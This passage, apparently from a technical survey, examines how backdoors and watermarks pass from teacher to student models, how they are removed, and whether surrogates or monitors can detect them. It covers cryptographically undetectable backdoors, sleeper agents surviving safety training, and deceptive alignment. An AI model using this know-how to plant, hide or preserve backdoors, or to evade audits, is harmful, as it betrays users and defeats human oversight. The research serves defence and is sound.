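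Experiments mostly suggest that traits pass more readily through unrelated data when the student and teacher share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base improved from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student based on Nemotron, from another model family, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a student of a teacher that hadn't been taught to count. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly. Blank and colleagues suggest that a steering vector's side effects on number predictions are specific to one model. For example, OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

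Students can inherit preferences from teachers with different initial weights, but when the training data is numbers, the effect is usually tiny. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models and counted a student as having inherited an animal preference only if it exceeded every control student. Among pairs of Pythia models, 97% of students passed when teacher and student were the same model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in the animal's probability. When the models had different initial weights and had also seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% passed, and the median increase among those was only 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that teacher and student must share their initial weights.

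Traits pass between different models more easily through ordinary language. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits crossed between models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. The French backdoor that De Muri and colleagues passed from Llama 2 to Mistral is consistent with this, since Alpaca covers many subjects and contains the trigger words. A word has much the same meaning in both models, whereas a slight preference for certain numbers may have meaning only in the model that produced it.

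### A third account: the trace in the teacher's answers

The experiments make more sense if frequency and entanglement are two ways of producing the same thing, a difference between the backdoored teacher's answers on the fitting data and the answers it would have given without the backdoor. Call that difference the trace. For a teacher that gives probabilities, one way to measure it is

$$\text{trace}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{clean}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

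with the average taken over the fitting data. If the trace is zero, as it was for the two-input network, nothing can pass through the teacher's answers, however strong the backdoor is. Some trace is therefore necessary, while neither the trigger's presence nor any particular arrangement of features is.

The toy model can include both sources. Suppose the teacher's trigger detector is slightly imperfect and also reacts to an ordinary feature $s$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ independently of everything else. The detector's value is $u=t+es$, where $e$ measures the entanglement, and the teacher computes $y=c+bu$. A student that can use $c$ and $u$ learns this share of the backdoor:

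$$\frac{p+e^2}{p+e^2+k}$$

Trigger frequency and entanglement add together. With $k=0.01$ and no triggers in the fitting data, the student learns 8% of the backdoor at $e=0.03$, 50% at $e=0.1$ and 90% at $e=0.3$. At $e=0.1$, raising the trigger frequency from 0 to 0.01 increases the share learned from 50% to 67%.

However large the trace is, the student learns about the trigger only if it represents the trace with something that also responds to the trigger. If the student receives $s$ and $t$ as separate features instead of $u$, and the data contains no triggers, it will copy the teacher's reaction to $s$ almost perfectly but learn nothing about $t$. A shared base model makes such a shared representation more likely, which would explain why the Nemotron student learned nothing from answers that helped the Qwen student.

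A student can also learn the wrong behavior from a large trace. De Muri and colleagues' Qwen student, for example, stopped refusing many requests even without the trigger.

Some of the best support comes from experiments that changed neither frequency nor entanglement. In Wang and Zhao's temperature test, the student's ASR rose sharply although the teacher and the images stayed the same, so the relevant trace is the one in the targets the student trains on. Masking the divergence tokens reduced the trace by removing the positions where it was largest, and left the rest of the text unchanged. Dubiński and colleagues deliberately enlarged the trace by keeping only the half of the number sequences most characteristic of their teacher, but they don't report a comparison without this step.

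Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's visible behavior poorly predicts what its students will inherit. They gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that expressed it. Putting the statements of that preference at the start of each document instead of the end left the teacher's preference about the same but substantially reduced what students inherited. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference and weakened the student's. Similarly, the BackWeak teachers had an attack success rate near 100% whether their students inherited the backdoor fully or not at all.

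The same experiments show that a supposedly "subliminal" trace can be visible in the teacher's probabilities. The students trained on those probabilities for ordinary text that didn't mention bears, but the teacher placed bear-related tokens among its ten most likely choices more than a hundred times as often as the base model did. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer dropped sharply, though some remained. Anyone who checks only the text in a distillation dataset would miss this kind of trace, because it is in the probabilities.

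None of the backdoor experiments reports the size of the trace. Until somebody measures it, the third account risks explaining everything after the fact, since one can always say there must have been a trace whenever a backdoor passes. The measurement wouldn't be difficult, because Wang and Zhao, and De Muri and colleagues, already have a clean version of each teacher to compare with. If the third account is right, the size of the trace should predict the students' ASR before anyone trains them. A harder test would be to match two teachers for the size of the trace, then train one student on data that contains the trigger words and the other on data that doesn't. If the first student still inherited much more, trigger frequency would matter for some reason beyond the trace, perhaps because seeing the words helps a student attach the behavior to them.

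## Can an inherited backdoor or watermark be removed?

Removing a backdoor or watermark should greatly reduce a model's accuracy on its ordinary task if the two share features, and barely reduce it if they don't. Removal is therefore a test of this entanglement. A user who has downloaded a suspicious teacher hopes to lose little accuracy, while the owner of a watermarked model wants a thief who removes the watermark to lose so much that the stolen model is useless.

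The cost also depends on the method. The watermark in the two-input network relies on the neuron $R(x_2+2)$, which is active on every ordinary input. Deleting that neuron changes the total on ordinary inputs from $x_1+x_2-1$ to

$$x_1+2x_2+1$$

which is always positive. The network now outputs 1 for everything, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and it still gives the planted answer at $x_2=-1$. Retraining what remains can fix both problems. The other two neurons can produce the total $R(x_1)+R(x_2)-1$, which solves the task exactly and is never positive at $x_2=-1$, so the watermark disappears.

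The 50-point loss occurred because these particular weights depend on the neuron, even though the task can be done without it. Entanglement can protect a backdoor from someone who only cuts or adjusts existing weights, but someone with enough data to learn replacement features may be able to remove it with almost no loss in performance.

### Pruning an entangled watermark

Jia and colleagues extracted copies of models protected by EWE, their entangled watermark, and then tried to remove the watermark from the copies. They first tried pruning, which deletes the neurons that ordinary inputs activate least often. An ordinary backdoor tends to sit in those neurons, but EWE's watermark uses the same neurons as the model's main task. Watermark success fell below 20% only after pruning had lowered the copy's accuracy by more than 40 points, which would make the copy useless to a thief.

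Fine-pruning, which retrains the network after pruning, was more effective. It reduced watermark success to around 20% before accuracy suffered, by which point about half of the neurons had been removed. Even at that success rate, an owner could prove theft with roughly a hundred queries.

However, this test favored the owner because the thief retrained the copy on labels from the watermarked model. Jia and colleagues point out that those labels contain information about the watermark even when the images are ordinary. The test doesn't show how well EWE would survive retraining on correct labels from another source.

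The same effect helps an owner when a thief adds a second watermark to make ownership ambiguous. Fine-pruning less than 10% of the neurons, again with the original model's labels, removed the thief's watermark and left the owner's in place.

Jia and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest change that makes a model assign images from other classes to a given class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the method flags that class and uses the change as an estimate of the trigger, which the user can then train the model to ignore. On Fashion-MNIST, a model with an ordinary watermark had an anomaly score of 8.84, far above the detection threshold of 2, while EWE models averaged 1.24. The ordinary watermark had pulled the source and target classes closer together, and EWE hadn't. This makes EWE hard to find, but it doesn't show that EWE is hard to remove once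 found.

A better-informed thief did much more damage. Jia and colleagues gave the thief the trigger and every setting except the source and target classes. The thief guessed those two classes and trained the copy to keep their representations apart.

| Dataset | Watermark success, no attack | After a wrong guess | After a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 41.62% | 30.14% | 0.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 48.81% | 22.82% | 6.34% |

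With ten classes there are 90 possible pairs, and Jia and colleagues argue that training a model for each pair would defeat the purpose of stealing a model. They also say that EWE depends on keeping its settings secret.

### An independent test of eleven watermarks

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tested EWE and ten other watermarks against a much wider set of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it made the watermark undetectable and lowered accuracy by at most five points. To set the detection limits, they measured how often 20 to 30 unmarked models per dataset gave the planted answers by chance. The limit for EWE on CIFAR-10 was 5.18%, so the attacker had to reduce watermark success to a much lower level than in the pruning test.

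None of the eleven watermarks survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, removing a watermark lowered accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, removing EWE lowered it by three points, and removing any of the others lowered it by at most two. Entanglement seems to have increased the loss, but not nearly enough to make the stolen model useless. The extra point may instead have arisen because the attacker had fewer methods to choose from, since EWE on ImageNet resisted every attack that modified the existing weights.

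EWE survived the attack that Jia and colleagues designed it to resist. When Lukas and colleagues trained a copy from scratch on the model's full probabilities, using the same architecture, the watermark passed to the copy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while most of the other watermarks did not. Using a different architecture for the copy removed EWE on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

Transfer learning removed EWE on both datasets. In this attack, the thief takes a clean network already trained on other images and trains it further on the watermarked model's answers. Lukas and colleagues suggest that EWE is encoded in low-level features, the simple patterns that a network's early layers detect. A copy trained from scratch has to learn those features from the watermarked model's answers, but a pretrained network already has its own. The copy of the two-input network lost its watermark in a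 similar way, by solving the task with features that didn't respond to the trigger.

EWE had also survived what Jia and colleagues called transfer learning, but their thief kept the stolen weights. They adapted a stolen classifier of German traffic signs to American ones. Retraining only the last layers gave 98.25% accuracy and left the watermark untouched. When they retrained every layer, raising the learning rate began to weaken the watermark, but the model lost what it had originally learned before it lost the watermark. The two results are consistent if entanglement protects a watermark only while the thief keeps using the features that the watermark shares with the original task.

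Removal was also cheap. Transfer learning on ImageNet took 23 hours and cost about $10 at the cloud prices Lukas and colleagues quote, compared with $43 for training a model from scratch. Data was a bigger obstacle. The thief needed about 5,000 unlabeled images for CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 for ImageNet, all resembling the original training data. When the thief used labeled images from a different collection, almost all of the watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet copies were too inaccurate to be worth stealing.

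A thief who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the watermark is gone, but may not need to, because one attack can remove many different watermarks. Transfer learning followed by training on softened labels removed all eleven watermarks tested, on both datasets. The evaluation predates the newer watermarks made from ordinary images, which may be harder to remove.

Average accuracy can also obscure the harm a watermark does to a model. Lukas and colleagues found that models with EWE or a simpler pattern-based watermark sometimes stopped recognizing an entire class. With 1,000 classes, that lowers average accuracy by only about 0.1 points, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who needed that class.

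### Four defenses against latent backdoors

The latent backdoor should be hard to remove, because it relies on the representation that the student uses to recognize the target person. Yao and colleagues tried four defenses on their face-recognition task, where the student was 91.8% accurate and the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%.

| Defense | Effect on the backdoor | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
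| Neural Cleanse | Found a pattern very different from the real trigger | Not applicable |
| Fine-pruning | ASR began to fall once 25% of neurons were gone | Ended below 11.5% |
| Blurring the input images | Brought ASR below 20% | Fell below 65% |
| Retraining more layers | ASR of 0% if retraining reached any layer before the backdoor's | Fell as retraining covered more layers |

Neural Cleanse can't examine the infected teacher, because the teacher has no output for the target person. On the student, it searches for a pattern that leads all the way from the image to the final label, but it fails. Yao and colleagues think this is because their manipulation stops at an inner layer.

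Blurring is the only one of the four methods that doesn't change the model. It reduced ASR faster than accuracy because the optimized trigger is a delicate pattern, but it also left the face recognizer wrong more than a third of the time, which is too often to be of much use.

The results for fine-pruning and for retraining more layers seem to conflict. Fine-pruning destroyed the student's accuracy, as expected if the backdoor and the task are entangled, but retraining one earlier layer eliminated the backdoor. This may be because the task shares only part of the backdoor's path. The student needs the target's representation, but not the connection from a colored square to that representation. Retraining the earlier layers on clean faces can break this connection while the student keeps recognizing the target.

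Yao and colleagues show in a graph how much accuracy is lost by retraining, but they don't give a number. The loss comes mostly from a shortage of data. People use transfer learning when they have too few images to train a whole network, so retraining every layer makes the student overfit. The user also doesn't know which layer contains the backdoor, so Yao and colleagues suggest working out the earliest layer an attacker could plausibly have used and retraining from there. This helps less if the attacker can plant the backdoor very early in the network.

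### Purifying a teacher before distillation

BackWeak passes to students better than almost any other image backdoor, yet it is easy to remove. Wang and Zhao cleaned their teachers with neural attention distillation (NAD), an older method that uses distillation to repair models. The user first fine-tunes a copy of the suspicious model on a small set of clean images. The copy then acts as a teacher, and the original model learns to match the copy's attention patterns, meaning which parts of an image its layers respond to most.

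The table shows CIFAR-10 results before and after cleaning. The students learned from either the original or the cleaned teacher through logit distillation.

| Teacher network | Teacher's ASR | Teacher's accuracy | Student's ASR | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.97% → 5.76% | 87.97% → 70.67% | 97.51% → 3.34% | 89.79% → 85.73% |
| VGG-16 | 99.89% → 5.79% | 86.14% → 77.12% | 99.30% → 3.23% | 88.90% → 86.28% |
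| RegNet-Y | 99.88% → 11.10% | 87.31% → 63.01% | 96.63% → 9.80% | 89.28% → 83.86% |

The backdoor did not survive in students of the cleaned teachers. The trigger worked on 3% to 12% of images in students of teachers that never had a backdoor, and it worked no more often in students of the cleaned teachers. Cleaning lowered the teachers' accuracy by 9 to 24 points, but their students lost only 3 to 5 points, probably because they also trained on the true labels.

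The teachers' losses of 9 to 24 points may come from removing an entangled backdoor or from NAD itself. Wang and Zhao don't report what NAD does to a clean teacher. If a clean teacher loses as much, the loss comes from the cleaning method and isn't evidence of entanglement.

Wang and Zhao concede that this fragility is a weakness of their attack. They think fine-tuning or realigning the teacher's features easily erases the small shifts in its probabilities that carry the backdoor to students. If so, a backdoor can be both easy to inherit and easy to remove. To inherit a backdoor, the student needs a trace it can learn, and even a faint one may be enough if it appears on every training image.

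A user may not need to clean the teacher. In Wang and Zhao's tests, students inherited much less of the backdoor when their training gave the teacher's probabilities a low weight $\alpha$ or didn't flatten them. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.1 raised the student's accuracy from 88.07% to 90.11%, and avoiding the flattening by using a temperature of 1 instead of 5 reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But each change still left an ASR of about 20%, and a low $\alpha$ is useful only to someone who has correct labels.

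Detection is less reliable than either of these. Wang and Zhao tested SCALE-UP, which flags an image if the model's confidence stays unusually steady as the pixel values increase. Confidence fell in much the same way for triggered and clean images, so the method couldn't tell them apart.

Wang and Zhao expect ADBA and Chen and colleagues' attack to resist purification better than BackWeak does, because the triggers in those two attacks can fool models that never had a backdoor. Purification repairs a model's weights, so it can't help when a clean model is just as vulnerable to the trigger. Failed purification is therefore evidence of a hard-to-remove backdoor only if the trigger has no effect on clean models.

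Someone who trains a teacher on untrusted data can also try to keep a backdoor out during training. Many such defenses try to separate poisoned examples from clean ones, which is difficult when the trigger is subtly entangled with ordinary features. Zhao and Wressnegger argue in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* that strict separation isn't necessary, and they propose a training method that works without it. Defenses applied during training don't help a user who downloads a finished teacher.

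### Distillation into a new network

Distilling a suspicious model into a fresh network is also a way to remove backdoors, and it works very well on ordinary ones. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or even whether a backdoor exists.

Distillation doesn't remove a backdoor when the teacher's answers on the data used to train the student contain a trace of the backdoor that the student can learn from. BackWeak creates such a trace in the teacher's answers on clean images. With INK, the trigger is already in the photographs, so collecting more clean data of the same kind won't help. A student that starts from the same base model as the teacher can also pick up a backdoor from unrelated data, as the students trained on number sequences did.

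The choice of inputs matters too, because distilling without real photographs can pass on backdoors that clean photographs would remove. Hong and colleagues discovered this and proposed a defense, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD, which users can add to existing data-free methods to make transfer less likely. Using real photographs of the right kind is simpler for anyone who has them.

Starting a student from random weights can be less safe than starting it from a pretrained model. In Lukas and colleagues' tests, the EWE watermark passed to a copy that started from random weights but not to one that started from a clean pretrained network. A user who distrusts the teacher may therefore be safer starting the student from a trusted model, preferably one unrelated to the teacher, but nobody seems to have tested this on backdoors such as BackWeak.

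### Cleaning language models

Many cleaning methods for language models need the original pretrained weights, from before fine-tuning, as a trusted reference. *MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) is designed for cases where those weights aren't available. It combines token splitting, which breaks up the units of text that the model reads, with a form of attention distillation.

A user who plans to distill the model anyway has other options. De Muri and colleagues left defenses to future work in the original version of their paper and took up potential defenses in the 2026 version. One of the original experiments already suggests a defense, because students inherited less of the backdoor when the fitting data left out prompts containing the trigger words. But the user would have to know which words to leave out, and the attacker chose them because they are common.

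Someone who doesn't know the trigger can still train the student on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues found that their backdoor didn't pass to student models trained this way, but Dubiński and colleagues passed a different backdoor through text alone by using millions of examples.

The user can also keep the model and train it further on good behavior. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that some backdoors in language models, which they called sleeper agents, persist through safety training. A later replication attempt, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that such durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original work implied. The results depended heavily on the model, optimizer and other training settings. One training choice that made backdoors more durable in the original work made them less durable in Llama models with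 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The replication also found that a backdoor sometimes disappeared early in cleaning and returned as the same cleaning continued. A single test after a short round of safety training could therefore give a user false confidence. These backdoors were trained directly into the model, so an inherited backdoor might behave differently.

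## What can a fitted surrogate reveal about rare behavior in the original?

An auditor who suspects that a model has a backdoor might fit a simpler surrogate to it and study that instead, because a small decision tree or a sparse network is easier to read than the original. But a surrogate fitted on ordinary inputs will probably show no backdoor even if the original has one. It is a student distilled on clean data, and most backdoors don't pass to such students.

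### What average agreement leaves out

People usually judge a surrogate by how often it gives the same answer as the original. If the trigger appears in one input per million, a surrogate can disagree with the original on every triggered input and still agree with it on 99.9999% of all inputs.

An auditor also can't measure agreement that precisely without a huge test. Suppose the two models match on all of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs. If their true disagreement rate is $p$, the chance of this result is

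$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003. At 95% confidence, the test therefore excludes only disagreement rates above about 0.03%, which is 300 times the rate of the trigger. There is only about a 1% chance that the 10,000 inputs include even one with the trigger. For a 95% chance of including one, the auditor would need about 3 million inputs.

Even a test that large only measures how the models behave on inputs like those it contains, whereas an attacker can send the trigger at any time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company could still have planted a backdoor and be telling applicants, for a fee, which small change to their details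 guarantees a loan.

A surrogate is also likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) compared small language models with versions simplified by tools such as clustering. The two matched more closely on inputs like the training data than on inputs that required the model to generalize. Each sometimes generalized correctly where the other failed. These models had no backdoors, but a triggered input is also unlike the data used to fit a surrogate.

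### Backdoors that queries can't find

More queries don't always help, even if the auditor chooses them cleverly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this with a backdoor built from a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. Their backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and checks whether the rest is a valid signature for it. If it isn't, as with practically every ordinary input, the classifier gives its normal answer. An attacker with the secret key can slightly change an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the classifier then gives whatever answer the attacker wants.

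Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof uses the standard cryptographic assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Whatever inputs the auditor chooses, the classifier's answers will almost certainly match a clean model's, so a surrogate fitted to them can't learn the backdoor.

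An auditor who can inspect the network might still notice the part that checks signatures, because this construction doesn't hide it. A second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues is hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. This stronger result applies to a few simple kinds of network with randomly chosen features and relies on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

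Most backdoors in practice come from training on poisoned examples, and cryptography doesn't protect those in the same way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of their training examples. The attack works only if the training procedure learns the rule that separates triggered inputs from others. A defender with access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

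Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two triggers based on secret keys. With the simpler key, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. With the key designed to make the rule hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

These results don't help an auditor who starts without triggered examples. Kaneko suggests that such examples could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack. A surrogate fitted to data that includes them could learn the trigger, but by then the auditor knows something is wrong.

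### When disagreement exposes the trigger

A surrogate that misses the backdoor can still be useful if the auditor runs it alongside the original. On a triggered input, the original shows the planted behavior and the surrogate doesn't, so their disagreement is a warning. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows when this kind of defense is guaranteed to succeed.

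They describe a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all networks of a given size. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. Knowing the trigger, the attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class that satisfies

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{but}\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

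The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which. This tests how well a defender can monitor a model in use. Christiano and colleagues chose this setup because the cryptographic results show that it can be impossible to find a backdoor without being given a suspicious input.

The defender trains surrogates on random inputs labeled by the suspect model. Suppose the backdoor affects a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, where $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, and each surrogate learns from 200,000 inputs. Each surrogate then has about an 82% chance of seeing no affected inputs and learning only from correct answers. The defender trains many surrogates on separate samples and has them vote on the input in question. If most of them disagree with the suspect model, the defender rejects the input.

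The guarantee depends on how flexible the class of functions is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign labels in every possible combination. If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. In the example above, a VC dimension of 100 would give the defender an error rate of at most about 0.15%, once there are enough surrogates voting. Rarer backdoors are easier to expose in this way, because the defender can train each surrogate on more inputs without meeting the backdoor. In a test of average agreement, rarer backdoors are harder to find.

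For large neural networks, though, the guarantee is practically useless because their VC dimension generally grows with the number of parameters. With a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee would be no better than guessing unless the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion.

Requiring a random trigger is an even bigger limitation. Without this requirement, the attacker could make the original and backdoored functions look alike. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original that outputs 1 on the trigger and a backdoored version that outputs 1 on a different input. The backdoored version would still belong to the class, and its output of 0 on the trigger would look normal to the defender. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so the guarantee doesn't cover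 most of the backdoors that researchers have tested on student models.

Christiano and colleagues have a similar doubt about the case that motivates their work. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well when it detects that it is in training and badly otherwise. In deceptive alignment, nobody would choose the trigger at random. They also find it unsatisfying to rely on learning for the defense, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model.

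### Learning isn't always possible or necessary

Disagreement between the surrogate and the original is informative only if they normally agree. Christiano and colleagues prove that for some functions no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger and a full description of the function. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, flips the output for one input, and scrambles the program so that nobody can find the change. A surrogate can't predict such a function on new inputs, so it would disagree with the original about half the time anyway. The proof relies on one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but a trained network could be hard to interpret in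 a looser sense.

In other cases the defender doesn't need a surrogate, for example when the suspect model is itself a decision tree, which checks a different bit of the input at each step until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If the inputs are random strings of bits, a leaf reached after $k$ checks receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. Suppose the trigger reaches its leaf after $k_1$ checks in the original tree and $k_2$ in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all the bits checked, and such inputs make up at least a fraction $2^{-(k_1+k_2)}$ of the total. If the backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion, then $k_1+k_2$ must be at least 40.

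In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs reach a leaf at depth 20 or more. The original tree therefore almost certainly classifies a randomly chosen trigger in fewer than 20 splits, which means the backdoored tree needs more than 20. The defender can reject any input that reaches such a deep leaf. This is much faster than training surrogates, but it works only when the suspect model is a tree. If a tree is fitted to a neural network on ordinary inputs, nothing in those inputs would cause it to grow a leaf for the trigger.

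### How well ordinary students would work as detectors

Experiments on distillation suggest that disagreement between student and teacher could expose many practical backdoors, even though the theory doesn't guarantee it. In tests by Mansurov and colleagues, the common-word backdoor hardly passed to students trained only on the teachers' text, so each student would have disagreed with its teacher on at least 96% of triggered requests. A more faithful copy can be a worse detector because it copies the backdoor too. The larger Gemma student that learned from the teacher's full probabilities inherited most of the backdoor and might have disagreed on as few as 14.5% of triggered requests.

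Mansurov and colleagues didn't test detection, so they don't report how often the models disagree on ordinary requests. False alarms could be a serious problem. If a surrogate agrees with the original on 99% of ordinary inputs and one input in a million contains the trigger, a million inputs would produce about 10,000 false alarms and one real one. An auditor could reduce the number by checking only disagreements that matter, such as when the original answers a harmful request that the surrogate refuses. Comparing chat models also requires a judge that can tell differences in behavior from differences in wording.

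### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may care more about getting safe answers than about detecting the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can sometimes get safe answers even when they can't detect the backdoor. The result requires no assumptions about how the attacker built the model, only that it is accurate on average, which the user can check. It does require a strong assumption about the task, which is that the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple pattern.

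Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. A user can then estimate the answer for an input $x^*$ that might contain a trigger without giving $x^*$ to the model. The user picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with $x^*$, queries the model on both, and extends the line through its answers to $x^*$. If the inputs are 8 and 10 units from $x^*$ and the answers are 26 and 30, the answer rises by 2 per unit, so the estimate at $x^*$ is 10. The inputs are chosen so that each one by itself looks like an ordinary random input, on which the backdoor is very unlikely to be active. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median removes the effect of the occasional bad answer.

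This method magnifies small errors. If the first answer were 26.1 instead of 26, the result would be 10.5, so an error of 0.1 would become 0.5. With $n$ input variables, the guarantee allows errors to grow by a factor of up to $20n$. With 100 variables, guaranteeing a result within 0.1 of the right answer would therefore require the model to be within 0.00005 on most inputs. Errors grow much more for more complicated polynomials.

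A second method builds a complete clean surrogate. It works when a few strong patterns determine the correct answers. Each pattern is whether a particular group of yes-or-no values in the input contains an odd or even number of yeses. The user queries the suspect model to find the strong patterns, then measures their exact strength on a small set of trusted examples. Because each pattern's strength is an average over all inputs, a backdoor that affects very few of them can't hide a strong pattern. This insensitivity to rare inputs keeps the surrogate clean, though it also makes average agreement a poor test for backdoors.

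These guarantees hold even when the attacker chooses the trigger, unlike those of Christiano and colleagues. But nobody has shown that recognizing photographs or answering questions follows such simple patterns, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. The repaired answers are also only nearly the same as they would have been without a backdoor, and they can still contain ordinary mistakes.

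Other defenses are easier for an attacker to defeat. The 2022 work on undetectable backdoors considered averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input, which helps only if those changes are larger than the attacker's. It also proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but can't be changed by further gradient-based training. This would stop a defender from fine-tuning the backdoor away, but it wouldn't affect distillation.

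### Sparse surrogates tested on triggered inputs

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence about interpretable surrogates. It studies language models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. One fixed phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German, with success rates of up to 99%.

They fitted sparse autoencoders to the models. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one point in a model and rebuilds them from a small number of features chosen from a large dictionary. If $x$ is the original list of activations, the reconstruction is

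$$\hat x=b+\sum_j h_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, and $h_j$ is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for nearly all features. Researchers use the features to work out what the model is representing. Antoun and colleagues also put $\hat x$ back into the model in place of $x$ and tested whether the triggers still worked.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model when the autoencoder replaces the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers. The French and German figures in the first two rows may come from different autoencoders.

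| Layer | Triggers in the autoencoder's training data | Dictionary size and target number of active features | French after trigger | German after trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | Selected runs | 16% | 0% |
| 26 | None | Selected runs | 75% | 92% |
| 15 | About 1% of examples | 32,768 features, 1 active | 82% | 92% |
| 15 | About 1% of examples | 32,768 features, 5 active | 0% | 11% |
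| 15 | About 1% of examples | 131,072 features, 1 active | 89% | 92% |
| 15 | About 1% of examples | 131,072 features, 5 active | 0% | 33% |

The first two rows show what an auditor who didn't know the triggers would find. The German backdoor would have seemed absent with the autoencoder at layer 15, but both backdoors would still have worked with one at layer 26. By that layer, the model may already have turned the trigger into a general signal to write in French or German. An autoencoder can learn to represent that signal from ordinary text, since the training data contained some of both languages.

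Including triggers in the training data didn't reliably preserve the backdoor either. The autoencoders with a target of five active features mostly lost it, which is surprising because more features should allow a more accurate reconstruction. Antoun and colleagues don't report what the model wrote instead in those runs, so the replacement may have damaged the model generally, not just removed the backdoor.

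All four autoencoders trained on data that included triggers, even those that no longer produced the planted behavior, had a feature that was active on almost every triggered prompt and almost nothing else. Reading a surrogate's features can therefore reveal a trigger that running the surrogate would not. Even without triggers in the training data, some features at layer 15 separated triggered prompts from others fairly well. But Antoun and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger. An auditor without the trigger would have to search tens of thousands of features without knowing which one mattered.

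A feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behavior. Some features in the model's attention layers detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing them didn't change the language of the answers. Removing a selected set of features from the residual stream reduced the share of answers in French from 82% to 3%. A surrogate that preserves the backdoor can therefore help remove it, once someone knows the trigger.

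Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, replaced parts of small GPT-2 models with much simpler matrices that could reproduce a backdoor. They could also use the matrices to insert, change or remove one. They built the matrices from activations collected partly on triggered inputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a replacement fitted only to clean inputs would contain the backdoor.

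In both studies, most of the backdoored model stayed in place. The evidence on surrogates that replace the whole model comes from ordinary student models rather than interpretable ones such as decision trees. That evidence also doesn't cover transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate what a layer computes.

### When only the surrogate has the behavior

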